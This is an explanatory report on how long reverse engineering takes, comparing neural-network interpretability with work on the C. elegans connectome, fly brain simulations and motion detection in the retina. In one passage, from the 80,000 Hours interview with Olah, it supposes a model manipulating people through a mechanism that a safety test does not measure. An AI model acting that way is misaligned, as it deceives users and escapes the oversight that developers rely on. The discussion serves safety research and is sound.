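# How long does reverse engineering take? Neuroscience, genomics and systems biology as guides to AI interpretability

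## What counts as understanding a system, and how is the time to reach it measured?

Engineers can build and run neural networks without knowing how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers in interpretability, a part of artificial intelligence research, try to find out by inspecting the internal parts of trained networks and experimenting on them. Biologists have long done much the same with brains, cells and genomes. Both groups practise reverse engineering, which means working out how an existing system functions. Biology's record is decades longer, so people cite it when they forecast how long interpretability will take, some predicting slow progress and others fast. What the record supports depends heavily on what counts as having understood a system.

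### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. In a common design, a neuron multiplies each number xᵢ it receives from the previous layer by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights determine how strongly each neuron affects those in the next layer. After training, they stay the same for every input, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input.

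An algorithm, not a person, sets a language model's weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values, which the algorithm adjusts after each attempt to make the correct answer slightly more likely. The largest models have billions or trillions of these values. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares the result to a compiled program. A programmer writes source code and compiles it into machine instructions, but training produces the weights directly from a goal, and interpretability tries to recover something like the missing source code.

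Older methods mostly identify which parts of an input mattered to the output, such as particular pixels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the network's internal parts and the steps they carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the aim as identifying the components whose activations cause a specific behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets a higher standard, a complete specification of the network's computation that might be as explicit as pseudocode. A researcher can meet the lower standard for one behaviour without understanding most of the network.

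Researchers hope to find features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, rather than to one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Olah describes toy networks in which the researchers had chosen the features themselves and so knew the correct answer in advance. When the features rarely occurred together, the network packed five of them into two dimensions.

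To undo superposition, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the original network's activations into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x is the original activation, x̂ the rebuilt one, h the list of feature activations, and λ the weight given to sparsity. Cirillo and colleagues note that the list is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher is looking for.

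### What it means to say that a unit detects curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation, though nobody trained the network to find curves. The paper splits the statement "this neuron detects curves" into several claims. The neuron must respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them. It must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it must have no important second function. Together, the neurons must cover all orientations.

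Each claim needed its own tests. The team adjusted images to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the result was always a curve. Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched one neuron's activations well. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. The evidence was less clear for weak responses. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's expected output across the dataset. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, since a closer look at many of the "unrelated" photographs revealed faint curves.

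These experiments mainly show what makes the neuron fire. To test how its firing affects the network's answers, researchers usually use ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. Biologists call this a lesion when they damage tissue and a knockout when they disable a gene. DeepMind (2018) observed that neuroscientists routinely perform such experiments but cannot match the precision available in artificial networks.

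To ablate a curve neuron, a researcher could set its activation to zero, to its average over many images, or to the value it takes on a different image, and then run the network again. If the neuron supplies information about curves, later units that use curves to detect circles and spirals should respond less, and the network should make more mistakes on images where such shapes matter. Its results on other images should hardly change. *Curve Detectors* mentions ablation as a technique but bases its causal claim on the synthesised images and on tracing which earlier neurons contributed to each response.

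In other image networks, the measured effect of ablating a unit depends on whether accuracy is averaged over all classes or measured for each class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit seldom lowers overall accuracy much but causes significant losses for some classes of image. Losses for individual classes may still be modest. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which criticises work that labels units by the objects they match, reports that removing such units causes an average loss of around 8 per cent for a class, and 50 per cent in one extreme case. A match between a unit and a concept therefore does not show how much the network relies on that unit.

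Replacing an activation with one from another input can give a clearer answer. Cirillo and colleagues used a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with the output that module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. A null result is harder to interpret, because a part can matter even when removing it changes little. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers deactivated part of a model and other components took over its function.

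### The argument from biology and the reply to it

The argument for slow progress is that biologists had maps and sequences for decades before they could explain function, and in many cases they still cannot explain it. The weights of a neural network are also a kind of map, so explaining what networks do may take decades too, even though researchers have every weight from the first day. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook consider a version of this argument as an objection to their own proposal that researchers should study AI systems as biologists study organisms. The objection is that after decades of effort, many neuroscientists admit that they lack a comprehensive account of how the brain works.

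They reply that biologists lacked the access that interpretability researchers have. Developers know a network's design, its training data and all its weights. Researchers can run any experiment they can think of with complete precision and observe all its consequences. They can also choose to build networks that are easier to study. Olah and the researcher Quintin Pope have each listed such advantages, including throughput, the number of experiments that can be done in a given time.

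The disagreement is about why biology was slow. Interpretability should go faster if biologists mainly lacked data, but full access to a model removes only part of the delay if they had trouble turning data into explanations. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure to simulate the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* to missing data, although the paper was proposing a large programme to collect more. By contrast, Quanta Magazine compares access to a language model to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode for every neuron, and points out that all the resulting numbers still do not provide an explanation.

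### Five places to stop the clock

People often have different achievements in mind when they say that biologists do or do not "understand" a system. Naming a stopping point, the level of understanding at which a case counts as finished, helps in comparing cases. This report uses five stopping points for its comparisons with biology.

- A complete map or parts list. For a nervous system this is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. For a neural network the weights supply the wiring immediately, but because of superposition they do not supply a list of features.
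- Measured causal effects. Researchers know what changes when they ablate or stimulate each part, though they may not know why.
- A model that predicts behaviour, including the response to new inputs and interventions. Haspel and colleagues define successful reverse engineering in roughly this way, as a simulation that reproduces behaviour under a range of conditions and disturbances, and they call prediction "only the first step" towards explanation. An exact copy of a neural network reproduces its behaviour perfectly, so for networks this stopping point means something only if the predictive model is simpler than the network.
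- An account of the algorithm, meaning the steps by which the system gets from input to output, in terms that a person can follow.
- The ability to repair or change the system on purpose, with the intended effect and without unwanted ones.

Researchers have also described the algorithm behind the curve neurons. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same team traced the connections back towards the input and found that neurons responding to edges feed neurons responding to lines, which feed the curve neurons. The circuit involves around 50,000 parameters. One author then set the weights of a new network by hand, following this scheme, and its curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. They did not match the originals' tolerance of colour and texture, so the hand-set version captured the core of the computation but left out some of the detail.

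A case may reach these points out of order. People may learn to change a system well before anyone can explain it, and a successful change does not prove that the explanation behind it was right. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet could change its knowledge of that concept by editing a different place.

The time it took to understand the curve neurons depends on what counts as understanding and when the count starts. The team grasped the neurons' basic function at first glance, expected to need a week for the whole family, and spent months. Olah had noticed in mid-2018 that the neurons formed a family, and an account of their algorithm, in the form of a hand-made circuit, appeared about two and a half years later, in January 2021. But *Curve Detectors* traces hints of such units in vision networks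 back to 2013, and counted from then, the same result took more than seven years. A complete parts list took longer still and may not exist yet. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found further curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed, about eleven years after the first hints and three years after the account of the algorithm.

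For an organism, the same choices can change the measured time from years to decades. Researchers have had much of the worm's connectome since 1986. Counting from then, they had already waited 37 years for a working simulation of the whole nervous system when Haspel and colleagues wrote. But Haspel and colleagues described the tools for recording and stimulating every neuron at scale as only then maturing, and if we count from when researchers had those tools, the wait had barely begun.

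Any estimate must also specify whether the work starts over with each new system. Biologists can often apply a finding from one species to another because of conservation, the survival of the same gene, cell type or mechanism through common descent. The corresponding hypothesis for networks, universality, is that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Curve detectors offer some support for it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a network of a very different design that also builds them out of line detectors.

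### Partial clues and top-to-bottom understanding

In 2021 Pope argued in an online post that neuroscientists had learned a surprising amount about brains with crude tools, and that it should therefore be possible to build networks much more interpretable than existing ones. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that people use "interpretability" to mean two different things. He used "ersatz" interpretability to mean collecting clues about what a model is doing, for example that it is probably representing a curve at the moment, and "real" interpretability to mean understanding what the model does, why and how, from top to bottom.

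Byrnes's example of a clue was a classifier trained to tell from a network's activations whether the network is processing something about blueberries. It would make mistakes, perhaps because the network was representing blueberries that were not in the picture, but it would still be somewhat useful. He expected such clues to help even with very advanced systems, but worried that real interpretability would eventually stall because some of a model's concepts would be beyond human understanding. Pope answered that clues and real interpretability lie on a spectrum, where better explanations cover more of the factors that decide behaviour and predict it more reliably. The spectrum fairly describes how explanations improve, but the distinction is still useful for estimating time, because a first clue can come many years before a complete account.

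Safety work may not need a complete account of a system. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described progressively weaker goals. The most ambitious is to understand everything inside a powerful system and so be confident that nothing unsafe is going on. Failing that, researchers might understand one part well enough to tell whether the model is currently being manipulative. If that also failed, they might still catch problems with some probability, which could let developers start again before releasing a dangerous system.

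Kästner and Crook likewise argue that an explanation can be useful without describing individual parameters. They cite CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This discovery made the mistake easy to explain and predict, although most of the model remained unexplained.

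However, a narrow check has to be reliable in the cases that matter, and a clue that holds on ordinary inputs may fail on unusual ones. A test for manipulation is of little use if the model can manipulate people through a mechanism the test does not measure. Olah regards superposition as the central difficulty because unanticipated behaviour could still appear suddenly as long as researchers do not know which features a network has packed into its neurons.

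## Why did the worm's complete wiring diagram not explain its behaviour?

The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal whose nervous system biologists mapped almost completely. Forty years later they still cannot derive most of its behaviour from the map. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm in the 1960s because he wanted an animal simple enough to study cell by cell. It is about a millimetre long and transparent, it breeds within days, and the hermaphrodite that laboratories usually keep has 302 neurons.

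According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Brenner's group began in the 1970s to preserve worms, cut them into very thin slices and photograph the slices through an electron microscope. The map that John White, Brenner and two colleagues published in 1986 showed about 7,000 synapses, the contacts at which one neuron passes signals to another. It still had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) presented a fuller version that combined the original data with new images.

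### A reflex explained early

A worm wriggles backward when touched on the head and forward when touched on the tail. Martin Chalfie worked out the circuit for this reflex in the 1980s, as a postdoctoral researcher in Brenner's laboratory. From the wiring and earlier experiments, he predicted that one set of interneurons, the cells that link sensory neurons to motor neurons, drives forward movement and another drives backward movement. He then destroyed those cells with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions. Chalfie told Scientific American that without the connectome he would not have known which cells were connected.

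Researchers had an account of the algorithm for this reflex at about the time the full map appeared. Other behaviours took longer, and by 2012 neuroscientists were publicly debating what the map had achieved. At Columbia University, Anthony Movshon said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything" and that nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that the connectome had helped researchers learn a lot about the worm's rapid behaviours and that her group consulted it before every experiment.

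Movshon and Bargmann could both be right, because Movshon was asking for a model of the whole system and Bargmann was counting circuits and hypotheses. The connectome had helped researchers study how the worm mates, lays eggs and responds to temperature and chemicals. X. Z. Shawn Xu had also used it to find four neurons that respond to light, although the worm lives in dark soil. But Bargmann's claim was about rapid behaviours. Scott Emmons, who mapped the wiring of the male worm's tail, said that behaviours more complex than a quick reflex depend on networks that nobody can interpret at a glance.

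### What the map leaves out

The worm's wiring diagram mainly shows which neurons are connected. The number of synapses between two neurons is a rough guide to the connection's strength, but the images used to make the diagram do not show whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell. In an artificial network, the weights give the sign and strength of every connection, and the designers chose how each neuron turns its inputs into an output.

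Researchers can estimate whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory from the genes each neuron uses to make transmitters and receptors. This often fails because a single connection may contain both excitatory and inhibitory pairs of transmitter and receptor. For example, the sensory neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY through one transmitter, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory.

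The wiring diagram also doesn't show how each cell behaves. Many animals' neurons send signals as spikes, brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses for which standard models exist. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) noted that genetic and electrical studies had consistently failed to find the classical form of these spikes in the worm, so its neurons needed a different model.

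Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in 2013 that a wiring diagram does not give the dynamics of even two neurons. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that two identical neurons inhibit each other and both receive a constant input I:

τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, I − w·x₂), and the same for x₂ with the indices exchanged.

Here τ sets how fast the neurons respond and w is the strength of the inhibition. If w is less than 1, both neurons settle at the same activity, I/(1 + w). If w is greater than 1, any small difference between them grows until one neuron is fully active and the other is silent. If each neuron also slowly becomes less responsive while it is active, the two can take turns and produce a rhythm. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases.

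The circuits that move a crab's or lobster's stomach, which Marder studies, show the same problem in a living animal. They contain about 30 neurons, and biologists have known the connections for decades. But neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, can make a neuron leave the circuit for one part of the stomach and fire in rhythm with the circuit for another. *On connectome-body models, hype and what we can learm from simple circuits* (Jékely, 2026) adds that the circuits differ between individuals and respond to temperature in complicated ways. A researcher could not predict any of this from the wiring diagram alone.

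### Comparing the wiring with recorded activity

For a long time, researchers could not compare the worm's connectome with its whole-brain activity, because the neurons look alike under a microscope and they could not tell which ones they were recording. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a worm whose neurons glow in colours that identify them. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the comparison then showed no correlation between wiring and activity. The result was controversial, but an independent team replicated it the following year.

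In 2023 other researchers published a map of the worm's "wireless" signalling, in which neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells the neurons don't touch. On average, neurons had more of these connections than synaptic ones.

The finding of no correlation is limited because the studies covered only neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons can be active together when a third drives both. Some features of the wiring are also informative. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites imaging experiments in which hub neurons, those with unusually many connections, were strongly associated with the overall pattern of correlated activity, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted the pattern.

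### Stimulating one neuron at a time

To measure directly how neurons affect one another, researchers have to activate one and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein that activates the cell, an indicator that brightens as calcium rises with activity, and colours that identify each neuron. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at a single neuron while a microscope recorded the others. They recorded 113 awake, immobilised worms for up to 40 minutes each. The atlas covers 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, which is 66 per cent of all possible pairs, counting each direction separately.

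Only 1,310 neuron pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to respond to each other, and the chance of a response fell as the number of synapses along the path between them grew. Yet a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no response.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the number of synapses between two cells is not enough to predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using connection strengths from the connectome, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and common assumptions about timing. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.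 When the team fitted the signs and strengths to the measured responses without allowing new connections, agreement improved but remained poor.

Part of the explanation came from 18 mutant worms with a defective *unc-31* gene. These worms cannot normally release the contents of dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides and some other signalling molecules. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs responded in the mutants than in the other worms, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

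The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. When the researchers stimulated it in worms without the mutation, three types of neuron responded strongly, despite wiring that suggested they should not. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that probably communicate only outside synapses. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as those between other pairs, some in less than a second, although biologists had mostly associated neuropeptides with slower changes.

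The engineered worms were not entirely normal, moving at about 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Wrong assumptions about how neurons behave could also partly explain the simulation's poor fit. But the silent synapses and the responses to RID do not depend on the simulation. The atlas was also better than either the synapse counts or the simulation at predicting which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms.

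### Models that needed the wiring

In November 2024 the same group, led by Andrew Leifer at Princeton University, posted a model that makes the connectome look much more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a noisy linear system. In its simplest form such a system computes the neurons' next activity from their present activity:

x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise,

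where x lists the activity of all neurons and u describes the stimulation. An entry of A can differ from zero only where the connectome has a connection between the two neurons. After k steps the influence of one neuron on another depends on Aᵏ, which can be non-zero for neurons that have no direct connection if a path of k connections joins them.

The group fitted A to recordings from the stimulation experiments and tested the model on worms left out of the fitting. Its predictions matched the responses of individual neurons 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. The model did much worse when the researchers scrambled the wiring but kept the number of connections the same, and it did no better when they added connections that are not in the connectome. The Transmitter reports that a version not constrained by the connectome also performed poorly.

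This seems to contradict the 2023 result, in which fitting the strengths of the wired connections did not help much. The results may differ partly because the models differ and partly because the 92 per cent score allows for variation between worms that no model could predict. The newer model may also sometimes attribute a wireless signal to an indirect wired path. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the newer model, thinks that wireless signals account for a minority of communication overall but may be very important for particular connections.

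The wiring diagram was useful only once the researchers could fit the connection strengths to thousands of measured responses. Even then, a model can fit the responses well without explaining them. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, said that "only the model knows where that causality is coming from". Neuroscientists with the fitted model are in much the same position as interpretability researchers with a network's weights.

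Researchers also cannot tell how the worm's signals are organised just by looking at its wiring. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), by Sophie Dvali, Leifer and two colleagues, compares the connectome with the 2023 atlas. Both networks contain groups of neurons that are more closely linked to one another than to the rest, but the groups in one mostly differ from those in the other. The exception is the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a separate group in both. Each network also has a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons, but the paper finds only one pair of cells in both sets, AVEL and AVER, which take part in backward movement.

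Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, chose a smaller target. They modelled 15 neurons that switch the worm between crawling forward and reversing. The activity xᵢ of each neuron follows

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ).

The first term describes the neuron on its own, which tends towards either low or high activity. The second describes gap junctions, electrical contacts that make the activity of two neurons more similar. The third describes chemical synapses, which have an effect only when the sending neuron is active enough.

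The connectome supplied the gap-junction strengths W and showed which entries of A must be zero. Everything else came from living worms. Electrical measurements gave the shape of f, and Morrison and Young fitted most of the remaining numbers, including the sign and strength of every synapse, to 22 recordings of brain activity.

The model switches between forward and reverse states at seemingly random times, with statistics close to those of real worms. Another 112 neurons drive the core group of 15, but the model takes the activity of those 112 from recordings instead of computing it. The model also leaves out PVC and DVA, two types of neuron with a strong role in movement, because the recordings did not include them. It therefore helps to explain how the core group responds to its inputs, but not how the rest of the brain produces them.

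### Simulated worms and flies

A model of the brain can also control a simulated body, so researchers can watch the behaviour it produces. OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the entire animal, is unfinished, and earlier forecasts of a complete simulated worm have failed. BAAIWorm, a more recent simulation, includes neurons, muscles and surroundings, and its worm crawls forward towards an attractive target. Its brain contains 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "whole-brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

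Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The distinction mattered in early 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a simulated fly. Eon had combined a fly connectome, part of a model of the visual system and a published model of the fly's body. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to make the combination walk.

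About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, a preprint in which a worm's connectome controls a simulated fly's body. The researchers randomly assigned signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons. They left the worm's synapses unchanged and trained a separate network to turn the activity of its motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The fly walked realistically, even though the connectome came from an animal without legs.

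The learning had taken place in the trained network, so the fly's walking was not evidence that the connectome was right. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the fly's body in this way might generate walking. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the brain emulation report, conceded that its fly was "not a full blown copy". The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's connectome into a controller that learns to move the body.

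The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* accepted the warning but criticised the experiment. Brunton's group had not replaced the worm's connectome with a random or scrambled network, so they had not shown that the wiring was irrelevant. One reviewer noted that worms move by bending rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Another question was how anyone would recognise a meaningless model if its builders had not made it absurd on purpose.

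Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* and trained no part of their model. They turned a connectome of the fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons, with settings taken unchanged from an earlier brain model. Two fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body. One converted smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and the other converted the activity of motor and steering neurons into movement.

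Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour and reached 95 per cent of them. When the researchers rewired the flies' neurons but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 18 per cent. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7 per cent. When the researchers replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 per cent. These results are much better evidence than realistic walking that the wiring matters.

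The simulation is still not a faithful copy of a fly. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, using criteria written in advance, and only seven passed fully. The signal for an emergency take-off failed to reach its motor neuron until they added an electrical connection that the map lacks. Almost any smell activated 68 per cent of the cells in a memory centre, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To correct this, the researchers had to reduce one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. Stimulating a steering neuron on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

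The untuned fly model started with more information than the worm's map alone provided. Software can predict from microscope images which transmitter a fly neuron uses, and therefore whether it probably excites or inhibits its partners. A standard spiking model also describes fly neurons reasonably well. The contrast suggests that a good part of the delay in explaining the worm's behaviour came from not knowing which connections excite or inhibit and how individual neurons behave.

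### How far the worm has got

Researchers have most clearly reached the first stopping point, a complete map. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten reconstructions of the worm's nervous system, covering both sexes and several stages of development. Researchers have also measured causal effects between most pairs of neurons in the head, but only by stimulating one neuron at a time in an immobilised animal. The effects of stimulating several neurons together remain largely unmeasured, and Haspel and colleagues have estimated how many experiments a full set of measurements would need.

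Researchers can predict parts of the system, such as the responses of individual neurons in the head and the switching of the 15 neurons that control direction. No simulation yet meets Haspel and colleagues' standard of reproducing behaviour under many conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain simulations of several species on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten.

Researchers can describe the algorithm for touch withdrawal and have partial accounts of some other behaviours, but they have no such account of the nervous system as a whole. They can already change some behaviour on purpose without fully understanding it. To check their light-sensitive protein, Randi and colleagues put it only into AVA, a pair of neurons that drive reversals, and shone blue light on freely moving worms. The 11 altered worms reversed more often than 8 ordinary ones. Nobody yet has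 a full account of how a worm decides to reverse on its own.

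## Why did explaining motion direction in the retina take half a century?

Biologists had the worm's wiring diagram long before they could explain most of its behaviour. By contrast, they had a good account by 1965 of how the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, detects which way an object is moving. They didn't find most of the cells and connections responsible until the 2010s.

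In 1963 the physiologists Horace Barlow and Richard Hill reported that some ganglion cells in the rabbit's retina respond to the direction of motion. Ganglion cells are the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The direction-selective cells fire vigorously when an object moves in a "preferred" direction and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite, "null" direction. The preferred direction varies from cell to cell.

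Two years later, Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, ruled out several simple explanations. Distortion by the eye's optics could not be responsible, because two cells looking at the same place could prefer opposite directions. Nor did the delay before a response change steadily from one side of a cell's receptive field to the other. (The receptive field is the area in which light can make the cell fire.)

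Barlow and Levick then flashed two spots in sequence, but the results were erratic, and they realised they did not know where to put the spots or how far apart. To find out, they moved an edge behind slits of different widths. A typical cell could distinguish the two directions of motion through a slit about a quarter of a degree wide, although whole receptive fields measured three degrees or more. They concluded that many small subunits are repeated across the receptive field, and that each detects the order in which light reaches two neighbouring places.

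### Two ways to compute direction

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt had proposed one such computation in the 1950s to explain how beetles respond to moving patterns. Their correlator delays the signal from one receptor and multiplies it by the current signal from the next. The output is large when the two signals arrive together. Barlow and Levick favoured a veto, in which a receptor's signal passes unless a delayed inhibitory signal from its neighbour cancels it.

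Suppose that receptor A lies to the left of receptor B and that both detectors prefer motion to the right. Each receptor gives 1 while a spot is over it and 0 otherwise. The spot takes one time step to move from one receptor to the other, and the delay is also one step. The simplest versions of the two computations are then:

correlator: C(t) = A(t − 1) × B(t)

veto: V(t) = max(0, A(t) − B(t − 1))

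| Direction | Step | A | B | Correlator | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Both detectors give a total of 1 for motion to the right and 0 for motion to the left. (The full correlator also subtracts the mirror-image product, B(t − 1) × A(t), so motion to the left gives −1.) A researcher therefore cannot work out which computation a cell uses from its response to a steadily moving spot, but can by using other stimuli. If a light flashes on A alone, the correlator gives 0 and the veto detector gives 1. If a spot moving left pauses between B and A, the inhibition wears off before the spot reaches A, so the veto detector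 responds.

The rabbit's cells behaved more like the veto detector. They responded to a stationary spot turned on and off. They were silent when a spot moved steadily in the null direction, but fired a burst if it stopped and started again.

Barlow and Levick also counted the spikes produced by two narrow slits of light, turned on separately and in sequence. With the slits 17 minutes of arc apart, they averaged 5.1 and 3.2 spikes separately, or 8.3 in total. In the null order the pair produced only 1.6, as expected from a veto. In the preferred order it produced 13.9, which a veto alone cannot explain. Barlow and Levick judged this extra excitation less important than the inhibition, although the two effects were similar in size at this separation.

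They were less successful in guessing which cells were responsible. They suggested that horizontal cells, which spread signals sideways through the retina, inhibit the bipolar cells that connect receptors to ganglion cells. They called this suggestion provisional, and later work traced the main inhibition to starburst amacrine cells instead.

### Finding the cells

A starburst cell's branches, or dendrites, spread out in all directions from the cell body. Unlike most neurons' dendrites, they send signals to other cells as well as receiving them. According to *Seeing in motion*, a 2002 news report, researchers suspected these cells of computing direction because of their position in the retina, but did not know how they might do it.

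To test the suspicion, researchers had to remove starburst cells and leave their neighbours intact. Yoshida and colleagues did this in 2001, using mice genetically altered so that a toxin would kill the starburst cells. According to *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* (2016), removing the cells weakened direction selectivity in ganglion cells and impaired a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Temporarily inactivating starburst cells also reduced direction selectivity. These experiments showed that starburst cells matter for direction selectivity, but not whether they compute direction themselves or only supply something the ganglion cells need to compute it.

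In 2002 Thomas Euler, Peter Detwiler and Winfried Denk measured calcium inside individual starburst dendrites while patterns of light moved across the retina. The calcium signal was larger when the pattern moved outward, from the cell body towards the dendrite's tip, than when it moved inward. The voltage at the cell body did not show this difference, so an electrode there would not have detected it.

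The experiment depended on two-photon microscopy, which Denk and two colleagues had introduced in 1990. The method excites a fluorescent dye with infrared light, which hardly stimulates the retina's receptors. With ordinary fluorescence microscopy, the light needed to see the dye would have strongly stimulated the retina.

### Finding the connections

Starburst dendrites release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, mostly during motion outward from the cell body. A dendrite that points left is therefore most active when something moves left. If a ganglion cell receives its inhibition mainly from such dendrites, leftward motion suppresses it and it prefers rightward motion. This explanation requires ganglion cells to receive inhibition mainly from dendrites that point opposite to the cell's preferred direction, and nobody could check that without tracing a large number of connections.

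In *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina* (2011), Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk used two-photon imaging to find the preferred directions of ganglion cells in a piece of mouse retina, then mapped the same tissue with serial block-face electron microscopy. In this method, which Denk and Heinz Horstmann introduced in 2004, a microscope photographs the surface of a block of tissue, a blade shaves off a very thin slice, and the process repeats.

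The wiring was strongly asymmetric. According to the summary in *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system*, about 90 per cent of the large contacts came from starburst cells whose bodies lay on the ganglion cell's null side, where null motion enters. Their dendrites point in the null direction, so they inhibit the ganglion cell when it should be silent.

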